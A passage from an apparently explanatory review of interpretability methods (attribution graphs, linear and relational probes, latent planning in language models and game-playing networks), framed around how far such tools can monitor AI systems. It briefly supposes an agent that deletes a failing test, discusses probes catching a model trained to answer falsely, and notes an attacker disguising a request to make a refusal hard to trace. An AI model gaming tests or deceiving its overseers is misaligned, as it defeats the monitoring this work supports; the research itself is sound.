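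*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the danger in a toy model whose circuit for computing logical functions is known. The transcoder could replace a deep, many-step circuit with a sum of shallow one-step circuits and still match the model's behaviour, and common sparsity penalties could encourage this. In the Dallas prompt, for example, if a Dallas feature can write "Texas" at an early layer and "Austin" at a later one, the transcoder needs one active feature where a faithful account needs two, so the penalty is lower. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

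This objection doesn't undermine the Texas step, because swapping it changed Haiku's answer. The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin is less certain. It may be a real shortcut in the model or partly a product of the transcoder. The direction of the error matters most for comparing easy and dangerous cognition, because a graph that turns many steps into one makes complex thought look simple.

Other groups can now make such comparisons. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model internals, several have re-implemented the method, and the open-source Circuit Tracer library supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters.

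Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they don't explain why the model attends where it does, even on very easy tasks. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came earlier in the text. It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt", although the older account of the induction circuit does explain this. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer.

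Attribution graphs also miss parts of complex computations, because attention often determines which item goes with which. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem containing a cosine it cannot calculate and told it that the user had worked out a final answer of 4. The model wrote an intermediate value of 0.8, and the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 instead of calculating the cosine. Safety researchers would like to catch this kind of hidden reasoning. But the graph couldn't explain why the model used the user's hint, because that depended on attention. The interventions don't explain it either, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed during those as well.

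In 2025 they suggested splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, such as "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". This is possible because the score is the product of a query, computed at the current position, and a key, computed at an earlier one, and both are built from features. But with about a hundred active features at each position, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs for a single head comparing two positions, and several heads may perform one function together. Another remedy is to train models with sparse attention from the beginning, which Barez and colleagues list among the ways to make a model interpretable by design. That leaves fewer connections to explain, but it doesn't help with models that already exist.

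Attribution graphs show only active features, so they can miss inhibition, where the explanation lies in a feature that something else has switched off. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for Jordan alone would have omitted the suppressed features.

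The mechanism is quite simple, so the difficulty comes from inhibition rather than complexity. This matters for safety because researchers often need to explain why something did not happen, such as why a model failed to refuse. They can find the missing feature if they can think of a matching prompt that activates it, which is much easier when the subject is a famous athlete than when it is an unknown motive. Inhibition may also make search hard to explain, because the model could have suppressed the options it rejected.

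Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with jumbled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, which stands for activity the transcoder fails to reconstruct. A transcoder learns features for what is common in its training text, so it misses more when the input is strange. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are a particular problem for unusual prompts and for prompts that require many steps. An attacker can therefore make the response to a simple request hard to trace by disguising the words, without making the computation any deeper.

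In 2025, attribution graphs could not handle prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. This was partly an engineering limit, which more computing power or better code might remove. The rest of the problem is the time researchers need to analyse the graphs, since longer prompts tend to produce bigger graphs and a researcher could already spend more than an hour on a single one. An agent's working context may run to many thousands of tokens even when the decision at the end is trivial, so this limit excludes most realistic cases of dangerous behaviour, simple or complex.

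### What happens on ordinary failures?

Anthropic's researchers chose their published examples, so a study that starts from models' mistakes on standard tests is useful. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models and tried to explain them. Unlike Anthropic's method, theirs builds graphs from whole activations instead of named features. It assigns credit by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the output, dividing the credit for it among the parts that contributed at each layer. It also follows credit through attention and can handle prompts of more than ten thousand tokens.

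For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then asked what produced the logit difference between the two. They accepted a pair only if substituting the better token led the model to a correct answer and the difference was greater than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. About 200 of the 926 failures, or 21%, met both conditions.

| Test | Failures | Average input, in tokens | With a usable pair of tokens | Explained, among those labelled |
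|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 54 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| Agent tasks (GAIA2) | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% | most |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 116 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |
| Coding (EvalPlus) | 270 | 169 | 19.6% | 24 of 34 |

The last column counts the failures for which researchers saw a cause, either in a heatmap of the input words or in a graph. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough yield of 13% to 18% of all failures on the three tests with counts. The labels involve judgement, and before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on only 50% of the mathematics and 47% of the coding cases. Agreement on coding later rose to 88%.

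Prompt length made little difference. The agent tasks had inputs more than two hundred times as long as the instruction tasks, but the share of failures with a usable pair was only slightly lower, and most of those pairs had an explanation. The researchers ruled out 68% of the agent failures because they could find no single better token that met their test. In those cases, the model may have been too weak to recover, or the mistake may have been spread over many tokens.

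Mathematics shows the opposite pattern. A wrong digit is easy to point to, so usable pairs were common, but explanations were rare. In one case the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately "1.4" and then gave 0 as the next digit instead of 1 (the value is about 1.415). The cause must lie in a calculation that the model never wrote down. The weak claim predicts this, but Tan and colleagues blame much of the problem on their coarse graphs, which treat each activation as a single unit, so a finer method might do better.

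The standard for an explanation was also lower than in the Dallas example. A typical finding is that a model told to avoid commas gave too little weight to the word "commas". This identifies the relevant input. In a test on 60 failures, masking an average of fewer than two top-ranked words was enough to change the wrong token. But the finding doesn't explain how the network weighs instructions against its habits.

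### One token and a long reasoning trace

Suppose an agent has to find out why some software tests fail, and after 3,000 tokens of written reasoning it deletes one of the tests. An attribution graph for the token "delete" would probably lead back to a recent sentence, such as "The simplest fix is to remove this test". That is accurate, but the important question is why the model wrote that sentence. Answering it requires another graph for another token, and the answer may lie in an even earlier sentence.

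*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each token in a reasoning trace depends on all the ones before it. A researcher tracing a token's causes back through the trace therefore has no obvious place to stop. Lindsey and colleagues needed one to two hours to get a clear picture from a graph when the method worked. At one hour per token, a 3,000-token trace would take 3,000 hours. Researchers also wouldn't understand every graph. If each graph had an independent one-in-four chance of giving insight, all five graphs in a chain would do so about once in a thousand attempts (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001). The chances are surely not independent, and a skilled researcher would pick promising tokens, but the odds of understanding the whole chain still fall with each added graph.

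Automatic methods have a related difficulty with long chains of reasoning. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) reports that when existing methods trace an output back through such a chain, they assign most of the credit to the intermediate tokens and little to the original input. The computation required also grows with the square of the length, so a trace ten times as long takes a hundred times as much. The paper proposes a faster method that treats spans of text as units, but it is designed to find which words mattered, not to describe the computation between them.

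Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, a point Bogdan and Macar stress in a post on their work. Suppose the agent gave "investigate" a probability of 60% and "remove" 40%, and the draw produced "remove". An attribution graph can explain why "remove" had a 40% probability, but not why this run produced it and another did not, even though everything the agent did afterwards followed from that draw. To learn whether the deletion was likely from the beginning, researchers have to run the model many times.

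Bogdan and colleagues do this with whole sentences. They regenerate the rest of the reasoning 100 times from a given sentence, do the same with an alternative in its place, and compare the final answers. If the answers change a lot, the sentence was a turning point. The method can handle long traces because it doesn't examine the network's internals, but for the same reason it can't show why the model wrote the sentence. Researchers could use it to choose where to draw an attribution graph, but in many traces even the decisive sentence may not contain a single decisive token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists this among the cases where attribution graphs give no insight.

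## Can probes recover relations and intermediate steps as well as single facts?

Probes can recover some relations, but not if researchers build them to detect one concept at a time. They can also find the middle step of some two-step questions, though the model doesn't always use the information a probe can read. Probes matter for safety partly because they are quick to run. A researcher can spend more than an hour on an attribution graph for one token, whereas a trained probe needs only about one multiplication for each number in an activation, so a developer could run one on every token an agent writes.

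### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe turns an activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for debt, researchers collect activations from sentences that do and don't mention a debt, then adjust w and b until p is high for sentences about debt and low for the others.

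Now compare "Alice owes Bob" with "Bob owes Alice". Suppose a model represented each sentence by adding one vector per concept:

h = v(Alice) + v(owes) + v(Bob)

The order of addition makes no difference, so h would be the same for both sentences and no probe could tell them apart. Separate probes for Alice, Bob and debt would give high scores to both.

Real models can answer questions about who owes whom, so they must store that information somewhere. A model might, for example, have a separate vector for "Alice as debtor". A linear probe could learn to detect that vector, but it wouldn't detect Carla as a debtor. Covering every possible debt among a hundred people, with one probe for each pair of debtor and creditor, would take 100 × 99 = 9,900 probes. A general method has to find how the model represents the relation itself.

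### Facts the model has memorised

Some relations are facts that a model learned in training, such as which instrument Miles Davis played. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a linear map could lead from the subject to the answer:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token, and o is the final activation, from which the model produces its answer. W is a table of weights, estimated by measuring how o responds to small changes in s and averaging over eight examples. The constant β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate that response.

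"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, a linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, none of the linear methods compared matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies.

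Naming an instrument and naming a chief executive each take one lookup, so the number of steps doesn't explain the gap. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. In OLMo-3-7B, linear maps matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then measured what the model associates with each subject before the prompt mentions a relation, using the neutral prompt "… is known for" and a variant of the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say.

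Linear maps tended to do better on relations where the model's eventual answer ranked higher in that list, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. For example, a model associates a country with its capital, but it is less likely to associate a person with their father, because few people are known for who their fathers are.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Maps do better when there are few possible answers, as with the gender of a first name. Both studies also score only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where people had studied, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match that token without identifying the university.

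Low scores may partly reflect the method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a probe directly on the model's answer probabilities and found linear relations that the older method had missed. The results varied with the model, layer and question wording. The questions had only a few possible answers, such as past, present or future tense, so the results don't show whether a better probe could recover chief executives.

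### Which attribute belongs to whom

A model can't have memorised a relation that it meets for the first time in a prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA short passages that placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in France's and Bob in Thailand's. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each name and each country, and treats items with corresponding tags as belonging together:

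activation at the k-th name = vector for the name + name tag k

activation at the k-th country = vector for the country + country tag k

To test this, they swapped the two names' tags and changed nothing else. Accuracy on where each person lived fell from at least 99% to at most 1%, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the countries' tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead of the tag differences had almost no effect.

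A linear probe cannot check whether two tags match, even if it reads both activations. Suppose the tags s and t are each +1 or −1, and the probe's score is w₁s + w₂t + b. The matching pairs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) should both score above zero, and their scores add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The mismatched pairs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) should both score below zero, but their scores also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. Multiplying the tags solves the problem, because s × t is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

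Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built this kind of multiplication into probes that read out whole statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse". Ordinary concept probes first find the names, countries, jobs and foods in a passage. A binding score then compares each attribute with each name:

d(s, t) = sᵀ U S² Uᵀ t

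Here s and t are the activations at the two tokens. U selects 50 directions, out of 5,120, that carry the tags, and S sets how much each direction counts. The method assigns each attribute to the name with the highest score.

They trained the probes on templated sentences about two people, using a 13-billion-parameter model, and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each passage contained six facts, and the table gives the share of passages in which a method recovered all six without adding false ones. The ceiling is the product of the four concept probes' accuracies, which assumes their errors are independent.

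| Text | Propositional probe | Same, with random binding directions | Ceiling set by the concept probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 0% | 68% | 93% |
| Spanish | 26% | 0% | 35% | 40% |

On the templates, the concept probes were at least 99% accurate, but they were useless for recovering the full set of facts once random directions replaced the binding directions. This is the clearest evidence that detecting concepts and detecting relations are separate tasks. On harder texts, most of the decline in performance seems to come from the concept probes rather than the binding score, since the propositional probe stays fairly close to the ceiling.

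The probes also worked in some cases where the model's answers were false. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the templates, the model's answers recovered all six facts in only 7% of passages, while the probes recovered them in 98%. After the researchers trained the model to answer falsely in Spanish, none of the facts it gave were right. The probes' statements still overlapped substantially with the truth, but they were completely right in only 9% of passages.

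The binding score can't identify who owes whom because it is symmetric, with d(Alice, Bob) equal to d(Bob, Alice). That didn't matter when the tests paired a person with an occupation, such as Greg with nurse, but a debtor and a creditor are both people. The score also became noisy with three people and did not clearly separate the second from the third.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, get somewhat closer. Their passages give each person or object several relations, as in "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found that activations form a grid, with one direction for which person the text is about and another for which relation holds. If Jose is the second person and residence is the second relation, "Berlin" is in the cell for the second person and second relation.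 Moving activations along the grid changed the models' answers as expected, while moving them in random directions had little or no effect. Examples like this one still don't test reversed roles, because a person can live in a city but not the reverse.

Models may also mark the same relation in several ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, tags based on order become unreliable in the middle of a long list. The models then also rely on the identity of the paired item and on more direct pointers to the answer. A probe that reads only the order tags could miss a pairing that the model gets right.

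### The middle of a two-step question

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall who his mother is. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied such prompts in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They checked whether mentioning the song made Stevie Wonder easier to read from the activations. They also checked whether strengthening this internal recall brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother.

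For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts showed evidence of both steps. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first step, so the middle entity was easier to find, but they made no more use of it in the second step.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest a reason in *Hopping Too Late*. The models they studied identified the middle entity in early layers but began the second lookup only in later ones, which may no longer contain the necessary fact. When the researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, at least one copy produced the right answer in up to 66% of the cases that a model had got wrong. This measure is generous because it counts a case as a success if any of many possible copies works, but the result does suggest that models can represent a middle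 step and still fail to use it.

Results on stronger models depend heavily on the type of middle answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training data. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The middle answer was also readable more often on the types of question that models handled well. If a probe finds no middle step in a question that goes through a year, the model may not have computed one.

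When an intermediate step is present, researchers can sometimes show that the model uses it. Replacing the intermediate step "Texas" with "California" made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", and later experiments used the Jacobian lens to swap intermediate concepts.

A task can also look sequential to a person without being sequential for the model. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. Each prompt ended with a question about what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes that predicted which box held each object stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%). Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about reached nearly 90% (chance is 50%).

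Tang and colleagues also searched earlier layers for previous states of that box and found no sign that the model worked through the changes in order. It seems to gather the relevant mentions all at once when the question arrives. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had reported that linear probes could read each entity's current properties and relations as a text unfolds, but it studied BART and T5, which are older models with a different design. If Tang and colleagues are right about newer models, a monitor may be able to read only the state that matters for the current question, because the model never assembles a full picture of the situation.

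### When a probe's answer is misleading

A flexible probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by giving every word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They define

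selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe identified parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network did so with 97.3%. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on arbitrary ones, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Because the network was almost as good at arbitrary labels as at real ones, its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

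Probes can also rely on cues in the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which capabilities a request calls for. The probes scored 94% on ordinary requests and 60% on requests with misleading wording. A classifier that only counted the words in the request scored 83% and 39%. The probes therefore picked up some information beyond vocabulary, but much less than the 94% suggests. Probes for lying face the same risk if the lies in their training data are worded differently from the truths.

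Even a selective probe may read information that the model doesn't use, as happened with the image models that count objects. But a probe can sometimes be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use the information it reads. A supervisor wants to know what the model represents about Greg's job even when the model's stated answer is false, as in the Spanish test.

A third problem is that information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Matching tags are one example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) describes another, in which models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single direction through that circle can't represent the order of the days, since Sunday has to be next to Monday as well as Saturday. A linear probe may therefore score poorly because researchers assumed the wrong shape.

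### Why not allow any map?

Switching to a more powerful probe can make success meaningless, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied tests that match a network to a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, change a variable through that map, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions researchers can match any network to any algorithm.

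When every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variable. To change the variable, the map substitutes another activation that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. In one experiment, such maps perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the indirect-object task, although those models couldn't do the task.

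To rule out maps that do the computation themselves, researchers have to assume something about how networks encode information. They usually assume that networks encode variables linearly, but this also rules out real structure that isn't linear. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers can at least repeat the analysis on a random network and distrust any map that works equally well there.

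The binding score of Feng and colleagues is only slightly more complex than a linear probe. It multiplies linear readings of two activations, and it fails with random directions, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. Probes can therefore recover relations, although those built for single concepts can't. So far, relation probes have succeeded mostly on attributes of people and objects in short, artificial texts. Monitors would also need to tell who is deceiving whom when either party could fill either role, and none of these probes has passed a test of that kind.

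## Has planning been found inside networks?

Researchers have found planning inside networks, most convincingly in small ones that play games. They have explained much of the planning algorithm in one of these networks. In language models, they have found plans for a single upcoming word, usually a token or two ahead and occasionally a whole line of verse. These results are the best evidence against the idea that planning itself makes interpretability methods fail, although none of the plans involved deceit.

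### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning as planning that a model does without writing it out. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later than the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

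Suppose a model is given "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from outputting "Austin" two tokens later, the forward condition holds. The backward condition probably doesn't, because the model would output "is" next whatever the capital was.

Under this definition, decoding a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict from the activations at "4" that "10" will appear three numbers later. But the model only has to add two each time, and nothing about 10 influences its choice of 6 or 8.

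They also tested a case that earlier researchers had described as planning. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, then trained probes to predict the animal before the sentence began. In Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. The rest of the prompt was intact, so the model could have drawn the choice from there. But the sentences showed little preparation for a particular animal, since a phrase like "a small, curious" could introduce a fox or almost any other animal.

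### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known example of planning in a language model involves a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning.

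The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line. In the graph for the word "like", they promoted features for comparisons, which let the line end on "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the earlier words too, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected a "green" feature from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break, several tokens before the model wrote that word.

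In a random sample of 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the injected word in 70% of cases. When they injected "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is good evidence that Haiku can write towards a word it has been given, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku selects such a word without an injection.

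The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, and they could not tell which. An auditor who finds no sign of a plan would face the same uncertainty.

### Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token. That token was either the line break or the last word before it, whichever worked better. For all but the weakest rhymers, this produced the new rhyme about as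 often as the model normally rhymed. It also changed the middle of the line, as when Gemma 2 9B's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters upwards.

Ma and Rui (2026) reach a much narrower conclusion in *Where's the Plan?*. They trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and in the largest model of each family the probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, this moved the model to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect. The rhyme in those models still depended on the last word of the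 first line, rather than on the copy of the rhyme that the probes had found. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%), but the contrast between models is very large.

The two studies disagree partly because they intervene in different places. Changing the last word of the first line changes the cue for the rhyme, which would affect even a model that looked up the rhyme only at the last moment. In a separate test for preparation, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Some of this could come from a shared subject, since a first line that ends in "light" makes a second line about the night more likely.

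### Planning one word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiment uses a much shorter plan. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". Larger models did better on nouns that need "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

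Transcoder features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". When a model had correctly written "an", Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, which made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often get the task wrong. Boosting random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect when the noun takes "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default and don't need a plan.

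The "accountant" features might raise the score for "an" directly, because they resemble the direction for "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features.

Smaller models can compute the answer and still fail to plan for it. In a task about dogs leaving a group, they computed that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog". Models of every size did poorly on a Spanish version that required choosing between "el" and "la", and the researchers found few planning features to intervene on.

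Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, and the evidence for such planning is mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its circuits suggest that it starts the second line with little information about how it will end. Near the end of that line, features detect the approaching line break and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model gets the rhyme.

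When Hanna and Ameisen injected a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it in about 40% of couplets, which meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, they took second lines written with and without the injection, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete them. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so it had not written the line to suit the new ending. They found some features that seem to prepare short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest model they analysed this way.

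Results for another small model are similarly mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 2B improvised on a poem task where Haiku had planned. On programming tasks, Gemma planned on some and improvised on others, with no clear pattern, and it sometimes planned towards a wrong answer.

Frontier agents may plan much further ahead than these models. Planning increased with size in Qwen-3, and the largest model analysed is small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after the model predicts the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train agents, a model continues from its own earlier choices, and this may reward planning more.

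### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search routine written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search routine. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations.

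To find positions that rules of thumb couldn't solve, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that a weaker network got wrong and Leela got right. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. To choose the knight move for the right reason, the network has to account for the rook move that follows.

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where White's second move would land, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela was right 15% of the time. Like the binding score for names and jobs, the probe multiplies readings from two activations, here those for the squares of the two moves.

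The network also uses this information. The researchers replaced the layer 10 activation on the future square with one from a slightly altered board. On average, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The same change to the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55. The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Removing that link, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

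They recovered where the network stores the later move and some of the routes by which it affects the first, but not the algorithm. They also didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela does consider alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can override the look-ahead, so finding a plan inside a network isn't enough to establish what the network will do.

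### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these studies is a recurrent network, which runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations from one move to the next. Researchers trained it by rewarding it for solving levels, but gave it no search routine or explicit model of the game.

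Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions trace routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, as we would expect if the agent were still working out a plan while it waited.

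Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Edits with random directions succeeded at most 34% of the time on average. They inferred from watching plans develop that the agent searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, but they did not trace the mechanism.

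Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did similar work on harder levels with a 1.29-million-parameter network. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan redirected the agent as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any of the three alternative directions, since some pushes would have trapped the box.

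They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It apparently does so to gain time to compute. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones. However, they found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare plans and pick the best.

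A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network and found a mechanism for choosing between routes. The network's activations form 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Many of the channels stand for movement in one direction. The network builds a plan in four stages:

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
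2. It extends these into routes, one square at a time, from both ends.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where a box has two possible routes, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections responsible for the last stage left both routes active. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those in the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Using this explanation, the researchers strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, and the agent solved a 40×40 level despite having trained only on 10×10 boards. The explanation is still partial, and 21 channels have no label.

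The Sokoban result is the strongest counterexample to the claim that interpretability fails on planning. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly explained simpler algorithms in language models, even though those networks are far larger. Sokoban involves many steps and competing options, so that kind of complexity doesn't rule out a detailed explanation. But the network is about ten thousand times smaller than the largest Qwen-3 model in the planning study, and its layout matches the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan about a given square. Even so, the 2024 study didn't find the mechanism that chooses between routes.

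### How would a plan to deceive differ?

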